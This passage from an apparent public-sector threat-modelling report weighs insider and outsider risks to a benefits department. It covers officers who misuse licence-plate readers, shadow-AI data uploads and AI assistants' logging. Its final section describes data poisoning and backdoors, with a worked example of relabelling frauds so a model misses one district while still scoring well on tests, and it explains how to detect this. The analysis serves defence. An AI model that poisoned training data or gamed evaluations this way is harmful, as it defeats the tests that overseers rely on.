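- Outside tampering: 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01 successes a year, or one in 100 years.

Outsiders appear slightly more dangerous, but nobody knows any of these inputs precisely enough for the difference to matter. The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of ten. (The insider's chance of success can rise only from 0.7 to 1.)

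| Change | Insider successes a year | Outside successes a year | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0084 | 0.01 | Outside |
| Insider attempts × 10 | 0.084 | 0.01 | Insider |
| Insider attempts ÷ 10 | 0.00084 | 0.01 | Outside |
| Insider chance of success raised to 1 | 0.012 | 0.01 | Insider |
| Insider chance of success ÷ 10 | 0.00084 | 0.01 | Outside |
| Outside attempts × 10 | 0.0084 | 0.1 | Outside |
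| Outside attempts ÷ 10 | 0.0084 | 0.001 | Insider |
| Outside chance of success × 10 | 0.0084 | 0.1 | Outside |
| Outside chance of success ÷ 10 | 0.0084 | 0.001 | Insider |

Insiders rank as more likely to tamper with the model in four of the eight variations, and outsiders in the other four, so the ranking is not reliable. The department has no basis for saying which group is the more likely threat, and it would be a mistake to spend the whole budget on defending against only one.

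The conclusion that tampering is rare holds up better. Across the table, the combined rate ranges from one success in about 106 years to one in about nine. The conclusion fails only if several inputs are wrong together. For example, if outsiders make 200 attempts a year and each has a 0.005 chance of success, the department should expect one success a year.

The most robust conclusion is that a single attempt by an insider is far more likely to succeed than one by an outsider, so one more corrupt data scientist adds far more risk than one more outside attacker. The insider's attempt is an estimated 1,400 times as likely to succeed, and it would still be 14 times as likely if the insider's chance were ten times lower and the outsider's ten times higher.

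Errors of this size are quite likely. Suppose the department has not caught any data scientist tampering in ten years, or 120 person-years. A standard rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of observations to get the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no cases. Here the result is 3 ÷ 120, or 2.5% per person per year, 25 times the invented rate. A clean record in such a small team is therefore weak evidence of a low rate, even if the department would have caught every attempt.

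The estimate also depends on whom we count. If all 47 people who can change the fraud model tried to cause harm at the same rate, they would make 0.047 attempts a year and succeed 0.033 times, over three times the figure for outsiders.

The department calculates expected harm by multiplying the expected number of successes by the average loss from each. Suppose insider tampering costs £3 million and outside tampering costs £1 million, because someone who knows the checks can keep it going for longer. The expected loss is then about £25,000 a year from insiders and £10,000 from outsiders, which reverses the original ranking. These figures leave out the harm to claimants whose payments stop because of a false score, so the department should record that separately.

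The same method can give a clear answer when the gap is wide. Suppose 1 in 500 of the 6,000 caseworkers tries to look someone up improperly each year, and 95% of them succeed, making 11.4 successes a year. If outsiders make 20 attempts a year to take over a caseworker's account for the same purpose, each with a 1% chance, they succeed 0.2 times. Changing any one of these inputs tenfold leaves insiders ahead. Outsiders would overtake them if the department had overestimated caseworkers' misconduct tenfold and also underestimated outsiders' successes tenfold.

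## Staff who use AI tools for unauthorised purposes

A caseworker who looks up her ex-husband on a work system has a valid login and is allowed to open his file, but she is doing it for an improper purpose. Access controls can verify her identity and permissions but not her purpose, so this kind of misuse gets past most of the defences that stop outsiders.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had searched a number-plate database in return for money. It decided that he had not broken the main federal law against computer misuse, because that law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, and this database was open to him, whatever his motive. An official who misuses a permitted search may therefore break only a workplace rule, unless some other law applies.

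### Police officers who tracked people with plate readers

The best-documented cases involve automated licence-plate readers, which are roadside cameras linked to software that reads the plates of passing cars. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use* (2026), the systems can also store each car's type, colour, location and time. Flock Safety, the largest US supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users. An officer can search its records without a warrant and can look for a car by its appearance without knowing the plate.

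A Washington Post analysis, carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), found that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing licence plate readers or charged them with it. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were following wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

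The police chief of Braselton, a small town in Georgia, used Flock, a licence-plate camera network, to look up the cars of his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The ex-girlfriend asked a mechanic three times to check her car for trackers before the chief texted her that he had used Flock. He said he had done it once. She learned the real number from Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles police search logs released under public-records laws. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before the charges went to trial.

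A Milwaukee officer searched for his girlfriend's plate 124 times and her former boyfriend's 55 times, according to Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns*, 2026). Flock's audit systems did not catch him, but a private citizen did by looking up his own plate on a public website. The officer pleaded guilty in June 2026 (Calvi and Mandella, *Former Milwaukee police officer pleads guilty in Flock search misconduct case*, 2026) and received probation and a fine a month later (Mandella, *Flock search misuse*, 2026).

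KSL's *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* describes a Kentucky officer accused of making 2,048 searches between January and May 2026 for two cars registered to his child's mother. He allegedly made 241 of them, about 12 a day, in the 20 days when she had a protection order against him. Flock's new AI audit tool flagged the pattern on a Monday in August and he was in custody by Tuesday, but this was roughly three months after the last of those searches.

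In none of the three cases did an ordinary supervisor notice first, despite the hundreds of searches.

### How common the misuse is

Published counts of alleged abuses differ because they cover different kinds of cases and because people keep finding more. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over Flock cameras, counts only cases involving romantic interests. Its list had 14 cases when Techdirt published *To The Surprise Of No One, Cops Are Using ALPR Cameras* in May 2026, and at least 47 by late August. The firm's separate database has more than 100 alleged abuses of all kinds, according to Common Dreams. The growth of the list probably reflects more searching by journalists and auditors, since many of the newly listed cases were older.

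David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the number of cases "infinitesimally small". Fifty officers among 140,000 active users is about 1 in 2,800 over several years, well below the invented rate of 1 in 500 a year used earlier for benefits caseworkers. But when the Post published its analysis, only about a quarter of agencies had switched on Flock's audit feature. One that did, in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the feature flagged signs of misconduct. In September 2026 prosecutors charged five more in Indianapolis (Cassel, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras*). If single departments can find five cases each, the national count is probably far too low.

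Punishment varies just as much. A Wisconsin judge rejected a plea deal and sentenced a former Menasha officer to six months in jail, twice what the deal proposed, according to WTAQ's *Judge rejects plea deal, gives ex-Menasha officer 6 months for tracking ex* (2026). An Idaho sheriff who repeatedly searched for his wife's car said he was checking the system's reliability. He resigned and faced no charges. At least eight states have a separate offence of misusing plate readers, but Idaho's attorney general explained that Idaho does not.

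There is less evidence about the misuse of face recognition. In August 2025 the Legal Aid Society asked New York's police inspector general to investigate alleged breaches of the force's rules (*Violations of NYPD’s Facial Recognition Policies*, 2025). In the clearest case, from Evansville, Indiana, in 2024, an officer used Clearview AI to search for people for personal reasons. Clearview matches an uploaded photograph against billions of images from the internet.

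### What a typed reason is worth

The usual safeguard against this misuse is a box where the user types a reason for each search. The Milwaukee officer typed "investigation" every time. The Kentucky officer allegedly entered a drug investigation, although the woman was not the subject of one, and the Menasha officer labelled his searches welfare checks.

Honest users don't give much more detail when they log a search. DeFlock Joplin, a group that campaigns against the cameras in a Missouri city, obtained the local police logs and reported that 85% of searches had a one-word reason, such as "drugs", and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. A reviewer reading those logs could therefore rarely tell a proper search from an improper one. A missing link doesn't show that a search was improper, since police often search before they open a case.

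A case number gives the reviewer something to check, and Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that requiring one would make lying harder. But such a requirement did not stop an officer in Evansville. FindBiometrics' *Indiana Cop Used Clearview AI to Perform Searches Unrelated to Casework* notes that Clearview required a case entry for searches, so the officer used the number of a real incident that had nothing to do with the people he searched for. The department caught him during an audit before it renewed its contract. Smalley's *Indiana cop who used Clearview AI facial recognition tech for personal reasons* reports that he had made far more searches than his work output could explain, and that his pictures did not look like the CCTV images investigators normally upload.

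A typed reason is therefore a weak barrier. It is more useful as evidence, because a false reason is a recorded lie and makes it harder to claim that the search was an accident. But someone has to compare it with the case file. If the benefits department's 6,000 caseworkers each typed 20 reasons a day, there would be 120,000 to check. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each could check about 210 in a seven-hour day, so checking them all would take more than 570 reviewers.

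Six reviewers could check a random 1% of searches. If they recognised every false reason they saw, they would almost certainly catch someone who made 600 improper searches, because the chance that none of the 600 is sampled is about 0.2%. A caseworker who made five would have a 95% chance of going undetected. Random checks are therefore likely to catch obsessive stalking but will usually miss a single look-up, which can be enough to reveal someone's address.

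The people who review searches may also misuse the system. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had investigated a colleague's misuse of Flock and had allegedly misused it himself. In Braselton, the offender ran the department. Someone outside the team and its chain of command therefore needs to check managers' searches too.

### The bills in Congress

No federal law specifically covers police use of plate readers, but thirteen states require police to audit their use. *Congress is playing catch-up with Flock cameras* (Jones, 2026) reports that Flock made its audit tool and case codes mandatory for police customers in August 2026. Flock also announced automatic lockouts for abnormal use and cut its recommended storage period from 30 days to seven.

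Members of Congress introduced several bills the next month:

- **The Flock-Off Act**, from Representative Thomas Massie on 2 September, would stop federal money from paying for plate readers. State and local bodies that want to keep funding under the relevant programmes would have to switch off federally funded systems within 180 days, according to Representative Burlison's office.
- **The FLAFO Act**, from Representative Greg Steube on 24 September, would generally bar federal agencies from networked plate readers unless they have a warrant, with exceptions for emergencies and some security agencies, as The Atlanta Focal's *Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (2026) describes.
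- **The Stop Flock Abuse Act**, from Senator Josh Hawley on 30 September, would require written approval before each search, routine audits by supervisors and deletion of data after 10 days, according to Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*.

Two days after Hawley's bill, Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a broader one that would block all federal use of the cameras and withhold federal funds from states that use them. All of these were still proposals in November.

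Hawley's bill deals most directly with misuse by insiders by requiring a second person to approve each search. In Braselton, however, the chief might have given that approval. Deleting data sooner would prevent an officer from reconstructing last month's journeys, but would do little to stop someone who searches 12 times a day. The bill would also shield driver data from public-records requests. If that includes search logs, it would block the kind of request that brought the Georgia and Milwaukee searches to light.

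### How an AI assistant changes the act

Licence plate readers made it possible to track someone without following them. An AI assistant can similarly search files that a person would otherwise have to go through by hand, and it can find someone without the user typing their name.

*Risk of AI Abuse by Corporate Insiders Presents Challenges for Compliance Departments* (2024), by the law firm Debevoise, warns that a dishonest employee could extract confidential information from a company chatbot and disguise the search as ordinary work. It describes a risk to companies, not an actual case, so the evidence is much weaker than for plate readers.

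Suppose a caseworker in the benefits department wants to find an ex-partner who has moved away. Without an AI assistant, she searches for his name and opens the files of the nine people with that name. His own file has an old address, so she opens his mother's, his brother's and a dozen more. By the end of the afternoon, the case-management log has recorded her opening 23 files, none of them for claims assigned to her.

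A caseworker asks the assistant which claimants have moved to the coast since March and have a daughter born in May 2019. It searches the retrieval store, pulls passages from 23 files and gives her an address in less than a minute. Correctly set permissions would not stop her, because caseworkers are allowed to read case files.

A caseworker who uses an AI assistant to make an unauthorised search may leave very little trace. A retrieval store often contains copies of documents, so the assistant can answer without opening anything in the case-management system, and that system's log will have no entry for the search. If the assistant opens the original files, it may use its own service account, and the log entries will then name the assistant instead of the caseworker. The link to the caseworker is in the assistant's own log, so whether the department can trace the search depends largely on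 what it chose to keep there.

| What the assistant's log keeps | What an investigator can find out | What the investigator still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The question | She asked about people who had moved to the coast | Whose address she received |
| The question and answer | She received one man's address | Whose other records the assistant used |
| The question, the answer and every record retrieved | Whose records the assistant used | Why she asked |

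The difference matters most when a victim complains. Officers who type in a plate number leave that number in the log, so people could discover the searches by looking up their own plates. If the ex-partner asks who has looked him up, a department that logs only questions will search for his name and find nothing, because the caseworker described him without naming him.

A log that identifies every record retrieved can wrongly implicate staff. If a caseworker asks a legitimate question about housing costs, the assistant might retrieve a letter from her neighbour, even if nothing from it appears in the answer. Someone reading the log could then conclude that she had looked at her neighbour's file. To be fair to staff, the log should distinguish the records that the assistant retrieved from those it showed to the user.

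Typed reasons also work less well here, since one reason would have to cover 23 files. But a question in plain language can reveal more about a person's purpose than a list of opened files. Someone who asks "where does my ex live now?" has nearly admitted to misuse. A careful person would word the question as a routine review, but several of the police officers took no such care.

The department can test its logs by choosing a claimant and trying to list everyone who received information from her file last month, including through the assistant. If it can't produce the list, it can't investigate a complaint from her.

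### How outsiders get the same information

An outsider who wants an address must persuade an insider to search for it, take over an account or get past the check that protects one. Persuasion can be easy when the insider is a relative. Putman (2026) reports in *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect* that a San Jose officer used his own phone to find a car in Flock and sent its location to his cousin, a domestic violence suspect, who then tracked down his accuser.

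Fooling an identity check takes more preparation. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, describes two successful frauds in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. The state relied on ID.me, which compared a selfie with the photograph on a driving licence. The man used forged licences that combined stolen personal details with photographs of himself in wigs, then took selfies in the same wigs. The faces matched because both were his, but the check should have rejected the forged licences. He withdrew at least $3.4 million and was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison.

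From 2018, two people in Shanghai attacked the tax authority's face matching. They bought identity details and high-quality photographs of other people, and used software to turn the photographs into videos of faces that blinked and moved. They then altered cheap phones to send the identity check these videos instead of a live picture from the camera. This let them register accounts in other people's names and issue false tax invoices through a shell company. MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million, but press reports at the time gave a similar sum as the value of the invoices, so the pair probably kept much less.

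Both frauds made far more money than a caseworker's look-up would, and the attackers could repeat them with each new stolen identity. But an account in a claimant's or taxpayer's name normally opens only that person's records. Someone looking for a particular woman's address would have to impersonate her, whereas a caseworker can search for anyone. Public bodies should expect outsiders to abuse face checks mostly for money, and insiders to abuse search tools mostly to look up people they know.

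### When the authority itself is in dispute

Some purposes are clearly unauthorised, such as a police officer using a plate reader to follow his ex-girlfriend, but in other cases the parties disagree about whether the purpose was authorised. The best-known recent dispute of this kind involves ordinary databases at the US Social Security Administration (SSA), not an AI tool.

In early 2025 the Social Security Administration gave a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) access to its records, which covered most of the population and included earnings, bank and medical details. President Trump had set up DOGE to cut spending and modernise government technology. Two unions and a retirees' group sued in federal court in Maryland. They argued that the Privacy Act allows agency staff to see personal records only when their duties require it, and that the team had not shown why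 it needed everyone's records with names attached. The government replied that the team members were agency employees who needed the data to find fraud and update old systems, and that courts should not decide which employees an agency may rely on.

Judge Ellen Hollander sided with the unions and blocked most of the access in March and April 2025. Her order still allowed the team to use anonymised data, and to see particular named records if a member explained the need in writing. In June the Supreme Court put the order on hold, with three justices dissenting, so the team could use the records while the appeal continued. The Court did not decide whether the access was lawful.

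In August 2025 Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration, alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud system without proper oversight. The agency said the data was in a secure environment and it knew of no breach. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that some of the agency's earlier statements had been wrong. DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and the agency could not establish exactly what they had shared. One had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to analyse voter rolls, though the agency said it had seen no evidence that the group received Social Security data.

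Using the unapproved server would break the agency's own rules even if the government is right about access, so a threat model should treat it separately from the original lawsuit. The model should record who can authorise a new use of the data and under which law, so that security staff don't have to settle a political or legal dispute by deciding whom to call an insider threat. They can still log what every authorised person does and investigate anyone who goes beyond the approved use.

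## Staff who put official data into unapproved AI services

Unlike the police officers who misused their employers' tools to track ex-partners, careless insiders put official data into tools their employers never approved, usually to finish a task. If a caseworker pastes a long medical letter into the chatbot she uses at home, for example, she sends a claimant's diagnosis to a company that may have no agreement with her department.

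Staff use of unapproved AI services is called shadow AI, a form of shadow IT. Shadow IT is rarely malicious, according to *Shadow IT* by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Staff normally turn to unofficial tools because they are struggling to do a task with the official ones.

### What happens to the pasted text

When the caseworker presses Enter, her browser sends the letter to the provider's servers. The connection is normally encrypted, so an eavesdropper on the network can't read the letter, but the provider can.

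When a staff member enters official data into an unapproved AI service, the provider usually saves the conversation in their account. According to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*, the NCSC warned in September 2026 that consumer AI services might retain such information or use it to improve the service unless specific privacy controls are in place. Deleting the chat may not remove it at once. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright case made OpenAI keep consumer chats that users had deleted.

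The provider's staff or contractors may read the letter when they investigate abuse or judge the quality of answers. Google has warned users of its consumer Gemini app not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

The provider may also train a later model on the conversation. People talk about this risk the most and often exaggerate it. A training video in *Artificial Intelligence at your fingertips* (2025), from Canada's Department of National Defence, shows a fictional Captain Smith pasting a briefing note on troop deployments into a public AI tool. Weeks later, a journalist publishes strikingly similar details. For training to cause that leak, the provider would have to train and release a new model within weeks, and the model would have to reproduce a note that probably appeared only once in its training data. Models can memorise training text, but they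 are much more likely to repeat passages that occur many times. Still, it is hard to remove a document from a model that has been trained on it.

A stored letter can leak if someone breaks into the provider's systems or the caseworker's account. Ordinary faults can also expose chats. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations.

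A government contract can change most of these steps. The table gives typical terms, which vary between providers and should be checked against the actual agreement.

| Question | Personal consumer account | Service under a government contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who agreed the terms? | The employee | The public body |
| Can the provider train on the text? | Often, unless the user opts out | Usually not |
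| Who decides how long the provider keeps it? | The provider, within the user's settings | The contract |
| Who can search or delete the chats? | The employee | The body's administrators |
| Whom does the provider tell about a breach? | The employee, if anyone | The public body |

Some public bodies run their own service instead. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built DHSChat, which keeps what staff type inside federal networks. Approval can also be limited to certain kinds of data, as in Canada's defence department, which approves Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, for unclassified data only.

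### The acting director of CISA

Madhu Gottumukkala became acting director of CISA in May 2025. Soon after he arrived, he asked for special permission to use ChatGPT, which CISA's parent department, DHS, blocked for most staff. That summer he uploaded unclassified contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). The article relays a Politico report of 27 January 2026 based on unnamed DHS officials.

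Security sensors detected the uploads, triggering several automated alerts in the first week of August alone. Senior DHS officials began reviewing whether he had damaged government security or broken policy, and met with him to go through what he had uploaded. The review's conclusions remain unclear.

CISA disputes part of this account. Its spokeswoman said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen points out in *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception* that this date conflicts with the reported August alerts. The alerts may have come late, or one account may be wrong.

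On 5 February 2026, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for copies of the documents and the review's findings. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. He set a deadline of 19 February, but no reply appears to be public.

A week after the deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reports growing concern about his qualifications, while a DHS official praised his work. Cybersecurity Dive lists the uploads as one of several controversies, along with a failed polygraph test and a long effort to remove the agency's chief information officer. These reports give little support for calling the move a punishment for using ChatGPT. SecureWorld notes that the insider threat guide CISA published that September does not mention the episode.

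This is an awkward example of shadow AI, because he had permission to use the tool. The dispute is partly about whether that permission covered these documents. If an exception names a person and a tool but not the kinds of data allowed, that person has to decide what to upload. Senior officials are the most likely to get exceptions, and they also tend to handle the most sensitive papers. In the benefits department, an exception should specify what the holder can upload and when the permission ends.

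### The flood victims' spreadsheet

The second case involved far more personal data. The Resilient Homes Program in New South Wales, Australia, offers buybacks, retrofits and relocations to homeowners in the flood-hit Northern Rivers region. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor at the state's Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' information to ChatGPT. It had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, according to the authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

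The spreadsheet exposed information about 2,031 people. Depending on the person, this included names, contact details, dates of birth, health information and some comments on their finances. It did not include bank details or passport, driving licence, Medicare or tax file numbers.

*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports that, according to officials at a state budget hearing, the contractor downloaded the file from the programme's Salesforce system and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, against government IT policy. They said the authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but the contractor first handed over the wrong files and the authority had to ask several times for the right ones. Forensic specialists then had to work out whose details were in the file.

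Janelle Saffin, the responsible minister, received formal notice on 7 July, almost four months after the contractor's upload. The public announcement came on 6 October (Saffin, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, 2025). Even then, the authority could say only that the breach might affect up to 3,000 people (NSW Reconstruction Authority, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*). Saffin told the hearing she was not satisfied with the delay. If the contractor had used an account the authority controlled, an administrator could probably have found the file in a day.

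The NSW Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that the data is publicly available or that any third party, presumably apart from OpenAI, has accessed it. It considers the risk of misuse low. However, a March 2026 entry in its public register of breaches lists how long the information was available as "Ongoing". Without access to the account, it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted.

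The contractor no longer works for the NSW Reconstruction Authority. An independent review called for better governance, training and data security. The authority has since limited manual downloads, tightened permissions and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. In the Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *Statement relating to the NSW Reconstruction Authority data breach* (2025), Privacy Commissioner Sonia Minutillo said agencies are responsible for making sure contractors follow the guidelines too.

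In both cases, the employer's monitoring revealed the upload. The Dutch municipality of Eindhoven also found its leak through analysis. Lintermans, in *Privacy and LLMs*, reports that many files about residents and employees had gone to public AI websites, and that the municipality notified the data protection authority on 23 October 2025. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, blames ignorance and convenience. A caseworker who photographs a letter with her own phone would leave no trace on her employer's network, so the known cases probably over-represent people who used work computers.

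### What the surveys measure

About 27% of government professionals say they use AI tools their organisation hasn't approved, compared with 34% across all industries surveyed. *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026) takes these figures from the 2026 Future of Professionals Report by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI tools to lawyers and public bodies.

The figure for Britain is much higher. Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* found that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51% did so every week. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,003 employees for the study in October 2025, at least 500 of them in the public sector. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the NCSC cited the 71% figure as a sign of widespread use. Microsoft, which sells a rival to those consumer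 tools, concluded that only "enterprise-grade AI" meets the needs of both staff and employers.

The two surveys covered different people, and the Microsoft figure counts anyone who has ever used such a tool, even once, so the gap between 27% and 71% doesn't show that British workers are less careful. The 71% also covers all employees, so it is not an estimate for civil servants. Both surveys rely on people admitting to something their employer may forbid and knowing which tools it has approved.

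Neither headline figure measures data leakage, because both count an official who asks a chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula the same as one who uploads the spreadsheet. Microsoft's respondents most often used the tools to draft or answer workplace messages (49%), which might contain personal details. Butler also cites a National Cybersecurity Alliance survey in which 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. That survey measures leakage more directly, but it isn't specific to government, and "sensitive" could mean anything from a meeting agenda to a medical file.

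If the 27% figure held for the benefits department, 2,700 of its 10,000 staff would be using unapproved tools. If 1% of those people pasted in one claimant's record a month, 324 records would leave the department each year. If 40% did, the total would be nearly 13,000. The 1% and 40% figures are invented, but the surveys are consistent with either, so the department would have to measure its own uploads.

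### Whether to block the tools

Official advice differs on how much blocking can achieve. In a June 2026 bulletin, the Pentagon's DCSA advised blocking unauthorised AI tools and directing staff to approved ones. On 7 September, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce unapproved AI use but not to expect to eliminate it. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended setting clear limits and openly discussing which tools staff want.

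The NCSC gave similar advice before most offices had an AI policy. In the blog post *Spotlight on shadow IT*, NCSC researcher Simon B (2023) called technical controls only part of the solution. If staff can say openly that a policy is stopping them from working effectively, the organisation can find out what they need.

DCSA and the NCSC disagree partly because they address different audiences. DCSA deals with firms that do classified work, where one leaked document may be very damaging and staff expect strict rules. The NCSC was writing for organisations in general. Both want staff to have approved alternatives. They disagree mostly about whether a blocked employee will give up, switch to the approved tool, or use the unapproved service on her phone.

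Butler argues that outright bans push the behaviour out of sight, but offers no supporting data. Whether they do probably depends on the size of the task. A caseworker can retype two sentences into her phone in a minute, but someone with a spreadsheet of 12,000 rows would have to move the file to a personal device first, which is slower and harder to excuse as a mistake. Blocking should therefore prevent a larger share of large leaks than of small ones. In New South Wales, the policy already prohibited the upload, and the authority added a block only afterwards.

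It is hard to establish whether an approved tool reduces leakage, because there seems to be no published study that measured how much official data went to public chatbots before and after a public body introduced its own. Asked in Microsoft's survey why they used consumer tools, 28% of people said their employer provided no approved option, and 41% said they were used to the tools from their personal lives. A new official assistant would remove the first reason but might not change the second. The head of CISA, for example, still wanted ChatGPT although DHS had an approved chatbot.

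The benefits department could test this itself. Its 6,000 caseworkers have an assistant and its other 4,000 staff don't, but the two groups do different work, so comparing them directly would be misleading. It would do better to give the assistant to half of the remaining teams, chosen at random, and compare uploads to public AI sites between the two halves over the next three months. An anonymous questionnaire would help detect use on personal phones. The department would have to tell staff about the monitoring and limit what it collects.

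A public body can also limit the harm from this mistake without settling the debate over chatbots. New South Wales's limit on manual downloads reduces how much data a careless person can upload to any service, and it would also hinder someone who wants to take data with them when they leave.

### What an outsider would have to do

In early March 2025, an outsider who wanted the flood victims' records would have needed a working login to the Salesforce system, or a flaw in it, and a way to export the file unnoticed. The contractor already had a login. The upload put a copy in a personal ChatGPT account, which an attacker might have opened with a reused password. The authority could not strengthen that password or see who logged in. Careless staff can therefore make an outside attack easier without having any contact with the attacker.

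But the thief intends to use the data, whereas pasted text usually reaches nobody who wants to harm the claimant. The number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to harm here, as it is in the Australian figures. Cyberattacks caused only 2,428 (about 6%) of the 39,407 breaches reported to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in 2025, according to its *Datalekkenrapportage 2025*. But one of those attacks, at a laboratory that worked for the national cancer screening programme, exposed data on hundreds of thousands of people.

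If each record pasted by the benefits department's staff has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching someone who misuses it, even 13,000 records a year would harm only about 1.3 people annually. If an outsider steals 100,000 records once every 20 years and misuses a tenth of them, the average is 500 people a year. These inputs are guesses, but outsiders would still harm more people even if the pasted records were 100 times as risky. The calculation leaves out bulk uploads like the one in New South Wales and the department's legal duty to protect every record, whether or not anyone misuses it.

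The department also has a better chance of containing a careless upload than a theft. A thief has good reason to keep the data, but the caseworker knows what she pasted and can delete the chat and help identify the claimants. Her help is most useful in the first few days, and she is less likely to offer it if she expects to lose her job.

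## Tampering with training data, models and instructions

Tampering changes what the department's AI does, whereas a careless upload exposes claimants' records but leaves the AI working as before. An attacker can alter the labels or records that a model learns from, the trained model's weights, the assistant's system prompt, or the documents in its retrieval store. Outsiders mostly have to do this through material that the department or its suppliers collect from the public.

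No government body seems to have published a confirmed case of an insider sabotaging its AI, so the evidence consists of laboratory experiments, mathematical proofs and two incidents at technology companies.

### Labels

Changing labels takes the least skill, because an attacker only has to edit which past claims the training data marks as fraudulent.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) shows how to make a model fail for one group while it works normally for everyone else. The attacker could only add examples, and did not know the model's weights or the exact training data. On a standard collection of small photographs, 126 added examples gave the model a 74% error rate on one group of similar images and barely changed its accuracy on the rest. Several existing defences against poisoned data had limited success.

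Small groups are easy targets because their members resemble one another, so a few wrong labels affect the predictions for all of them. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that flipping labels cut accuracy on one small group to 2.8%, but was less effective on larger groups and much less effective on the whole population.

Suppose a data scientist in the benefits department wants the fraud model to ignore false claims from one district, where her accomplices live. The figures here are invented. The department has 50,000 past claims that investigators have checked, 5,000 of them fraudulent. The district accounts for 2,000 of the claims and 400 of the frauds. She relabels 300 of those 400 as honest, which changes 0.6% of the data.

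Her team trains the model on 40,000 claims and tests it on the other 10,000, chosen at random. The old model got 95% of test claims right and caught 80% of frauds in every district. Suppose the new model catches only 20% of frauds in the target district and behaves as before elsewhere.

| Test result | Old model, true labels | New model, true labels | New model, edited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
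| Frauds caught, all districts | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 752 of 1,000 (75%) | 740 of 940 (79%) |
| Frauds caught, target district | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

The new model misses 48 more frauds, which lowers its accuracy on 10,000 claims by only about half a percentage point. The team would probably see an even smaller drop, because its test labels come from the table she edited. Sixty of the district's 80 test frauds are now labelled "honest", and the model passes most of them, which the test counts as correct. The old model would score 94.6% on the same edited labels, so the sabotaged model would score higher than the old one on the team's usual test.

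Measuring the share of known frauds the model catches in each district reveals the attack. Even with the edited labels, the old model would catch about 16 of the district's 20 remaining frauds, so a drop to four is far too large to be chance.

She could defeat this test by relabelling all 400 frauds, which would leave none in the district to test with. She could also choose a group that nobody checks, such as claimants with a particular employer. The department should therefore take its test labels from a record she cannot edit, such as the investigators' original decisions. Comparing that record with the training table would expose all 300 changes, whichever group she chose. Subgroup tests also produce false alarms. If the team tests 100 groups, two or three will probably look unusually bad by chance.

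The attack might fail if the model has no information about where claimants live and the district's claims look like claims from elsewhere. The model would then have little basis for linking the wrong labels to the district.

Outsiders cannot edit the labels, but a gang could file false claims and hope that investigators clear them, since the department would then store them as honest examples. To have the same effect as the data scientist's afternoon of work, the gang would have to get about 300 false claims past investigators. The outside labelling firm has more access than the gang but less than the data scientist. If it labels 1% of past claims, it handles 500, but a random 500 would include only about four frauds from the district. The department should therefore avoid giving the firm whole districts at a time.

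### Training records

An attacker who can add or rewrite whole records can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary tests rarely expose the backdoor.

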